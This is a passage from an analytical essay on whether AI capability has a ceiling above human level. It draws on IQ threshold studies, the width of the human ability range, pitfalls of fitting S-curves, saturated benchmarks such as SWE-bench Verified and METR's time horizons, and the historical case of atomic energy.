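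The evidence on lower thresholds is better. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or even becomes harmful, above an IQ of 100 or 120, and found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping. It used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in Britain and the United States to compare ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. A straight line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation on average, depending on the type of outcome. A curve explained only another 0.1% on average, and most of the larger bends did not recur in other groups or years.

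That is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, which is 1.3 standard deviations above average, but it provides very little evidence about one at 145, or +3. A representative sample of 48,558 people would contain about 66 above +3 and one or two above +4. Even if the benefits of ability stopped at +3, letting the line bend there would typically explain less than 0.01% more of the variation in an outcome, too little for the researchers to have noticed.

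Studies of gifted people have a different problem, called range restriction. Suppose ability correlates at 0.5 with success in the whole population, and each extra point of ability adds the same amount to success at every level. Within the top 1%, people differ much less in ability but just as much in luck, health and ambition, so the correlation falls to about 0.18. A researcher who studied only very able people might conclude that ability had stopped mattering, although its effect per point hadn't changed.

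It helps to give such people a test hard enough to separate them. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, begun in the United States in 1971, children of about 13 took a university entrance exam meant for students several years older. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,975 of them who had scored in the top 1% for their age. Twenty years after the test, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, registered a patent or won tenure at a leading university. On a normal distribution, these two quarters differ by only about 0.7 standard deviations.

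A later report covered 320 people whose childhood scores had put them in the top one in 10,000, or about +3.7. By the age of 38, 44% had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American adults. The talent search itself may have helped them by encouraging their families and creating opportunities, and universities award doctorates partly for the abilities such tests measure. Still, these are the best data on people near or above +3, and they show no sign that greater ability stops helping at that level.

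This doesn't mean that the slope continues to +10, because much stays the same from one person to another. Everyone in these studies had one body, a working life of a few decades and neurons that fire at about the same speed. We can learn how much leg strength matters to speed by comparing runners, but we would learn almost nothing about how fast a vehicle with wheels could go. The slope might get steeper on tasks where a mind could hold a whole problem at once instead of splitting it up as people must, or flatten on tasks that have a best possible result. The rewards could also shrink for a social reason, since a country would still have only one prime minister if everyone in it became cleverer.

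Barak and Edelman give a theoretical reason to expect no dramatic change above human level. Once a computer passes a fairly low threshold of complexity, it is "universal", meaning that with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can. They suggest that humans have passed a similar threshold, especially since language and printing allowed people to combine their knowledge, and that there is no further threshold above it. On this view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes mainly because he lived later.

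Universality guarantees only that a machine would finish eventually. The UNIVAC of 1951 performed about 2,000 operations a second. Given enough memory, it could have run a modern language model, but if each word needed 100 billion operations, it would have taken about a year and a half to produce one. Barak and Edelman accept that resources become the limit once a system is universal. A system with vastly more resources could therefore be vastly more capable in practice, even if humans could in principle think anything it could.

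### The width of the human range

Other writers try to place human ability on a scale that includes animals. Yudkowsky's best-known picture is a line with a mouse and a chimpanzee well apart towards one end, followed by the village idiot and Einstein, who almost touch. All human brains have nearly the same design, and it took far more evolution to get from a mouse to a chimpanzee than from an average person to Einstein. If the picture is right, an AI system that took decades to reach average human ability might pass Einstein almost immediately. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* puts reaching average ability and passing Einstein on consecutive days.

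AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. The organisation also measured how long machines took to cross the range:

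| Task | Part of the human range crossed | Approximate time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to world champion | 40 years |
| Checkers | From a respectable amateur to one of the best players ever | 40 years |
| Go | Most of the range from beginner to professional | 25 years |
| The quiz show Jeopardy! | From weaker champions to better than the best | 2–3 years |

The sample is small and consists mostly of board games, as AI Impacts acknowledges. It may also be biased towards slow crossings. A commenter at Slate Star Codex pointed out that people only compare humans with computers in fields where both have a chance. The sample therefore leaves out tasks, such as spreadsheet calculations, on which machines went from useless to unbeatable in one step.

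In the Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander found the timings convincing but couldn't see how to reconcile them with the similarity of human brains. He considered several explanations, including AI Impacts' proposal that everyone carries small harmful mutations, which could make people differ a lot in performance even though their brains share one design. Breaking random parts of a machine makes it worse, but this doesn't show how hard the machine would be to improve.

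Another possibility is that brains evolved for other tasks and play chess very inefficiently, like a child with a powerful computer who builds a calculator inside a video game because her parents have locked everything else. The best players might be those who can use more of their brain's computing power for chess. This explanation seems to fit driving less well, because driving relies on sight and movement, which brains did evolve for, and self-driving cars had still been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers when he wrote. He also thought that machines might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, though it would be odd for the average to fall within the human range so often.

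He thought the best-fitting explanation was that humans really are far beyond other animals. If a mouse scored 10 on some scale, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, most of the range would lie between humans. He tried to check this with a measure that compares brain size with body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The result depends on whether we compare ratios or differences. Chimpanzees score five times as high as mice, while humans score only three times as high as chimpanzees, but the difference between mice and chimpanzees is 2 and the difference between chimpanzees and humans is 5.

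AI Impacts says that it doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above humans. Alexander draws two opposing conclusions from a wide range. Steady progress would take a long time to cross it. But if evolution crossed it so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as whales grew enormous within a few million years.

The games in the table show that the width of the human range is a poor guide to how much room for improvement remains above it. Machines took about forty years to cross that range in both chess and checkers, but Marion Tinsley was nearly perfect at checkers, while the best human chess players were far from perfect. A wide range is still evidence that AI may take a long time to go from mediocre to excellent.

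### Fitting a curve before it bends

Many kinds of progress follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. It is tempting to fit such a curve to the record so far and read off the ceiling. The usual formula, for a quantity that starts at 1, is

*y* = *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*g*^(−*t*))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *t* is the time in years and *g* is roughly the factor by which *y* grows each year at first. While *y* is far below *K*, the ceiling has hardly any effect and the formula is almost the same as *y* = *gᵗ*. The table shows three such curves, with *g* set to 2.05 for the first and 2 for the others.

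| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.07 | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 8.01 | 7.94 | 7.99 |
| 5 | 27 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 93 | 506 | 929 |
| 20 | 100 | 999 | 9,906 |

For the first three years the curves differ by about 2% at most, so a forecaster whose measurements have an error of 5% couldn't tell them apart, even though one ceiling is a hundred times as high as another. By year five the lowest curve has started to fall behind, but the other two still look the same. Three years of data would therefore be enough to estimate the growth rate, but would reveal almost nothing about the height of the ceiling.

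In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made a forecast of this kind by fitting an S-curve to the population of the United States from 1790 to 1910. They calculated a ceiling of about 197 million. The curve fit the data very well and was still only about 2% too low in 1950. But the population kept growing, and the 2020 census counted 331 million. Their data had ended just before the curve was supposed to bend. The birth rate, immigration and medicine later changed in ways that no one could have foreseen from earlier censuses.

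An exponential curve fitted to the same early data would fail in the opposite way, by continuing to double after the real quantity had stopped. To choose between the two curves, a forecaster needs information beyond the early data, such as a proved bound or a shortage of some input. Jones could predict perfect play in Hex because he had already seen programs reach it on smaller boards. Even when one method approaches a real ceiling, a different method may exceed it, as adding a second material did for solar cells.

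### When the test runs out

A curve of test scores can also flatten because of the test itself. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. To solve one, an AI system has to change the code so that it passes a hidden set of checks. In February 2026 OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had checks that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

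A perfect programmer whose solutions failed on those 82 problems would score about 84%. Leading models' scores would then level off in the low eighties, which might look like programming ability approaching its limit. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise scores without improving ability. Because the two faults have opposite effects on scores, a plateau near the top doesn't show whether the models are still improving. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) rated the benchmark "Flawed".

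METR has a different problem. To estimate the length of task that a system completes half the time, it needs tasks that the system often fails, and it no longer has enough of them for the most capable systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Two later systems could both get that result even if one could manage 20-hour tasks and the other 2,000-hour tasks.

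The same limit weakens claims of continued rapid growth. METR measured the earlier doublings with tasks of known length, but extending the trend to month-long tasks relies on the curve alone. Checking that extension would require longer tasks, which are expensive to create because METR has to find out how long skilled people take to complete them.

### Atomic energy in the 1920s

One objection to any general appeal to diminishing returns is that the same reasoning would have ruled out atomic energy in the 1920s. After centuries of effort, the best explosives of 1925 released about twice as much energy per kilogram as medieval gunpowder. Someone who projected that trend would have expected a few more small improvements. In 1945 the United States exploded nuclear fission bombs. Fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases more than ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of any chemical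 explosive.

The trend in explosives reflected a real limit on chemical reactions, none of which has come close to releasing as much energy per kilogram as fission. The projection would have failed because it treated this limit on chemistry as a limit on energy in general, and the forecaster could not have learned about the energy in atomic nuclei from the record of explosives.

A sceptic can reply that such breakthroughs are rare and that we choose them in hindsight. People remember atomic energy more readily than the fields in which progress slowed and no breakthrough followed. Airliners, for example, cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s. A fair test would take all the fields in which progress seemed to be slowing in 1925 and count how many later had a breakthrough on this scale. Without that count, atomic energy shows that a sudden escape from diminishing returns is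 possible, but not that we should expect one.

The example is also less surprising than the objection suggests. New measurements had shown that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom, and in 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that stars might run on the difference. He wondered whether people would ever control that source of energy, but he didn't know how they could, and fission wasn't discovered until 1938. Still, a forecaster in the 1920s who had looked at the physics instead of the trend in explosives would have known that a far larger store of energy existed.
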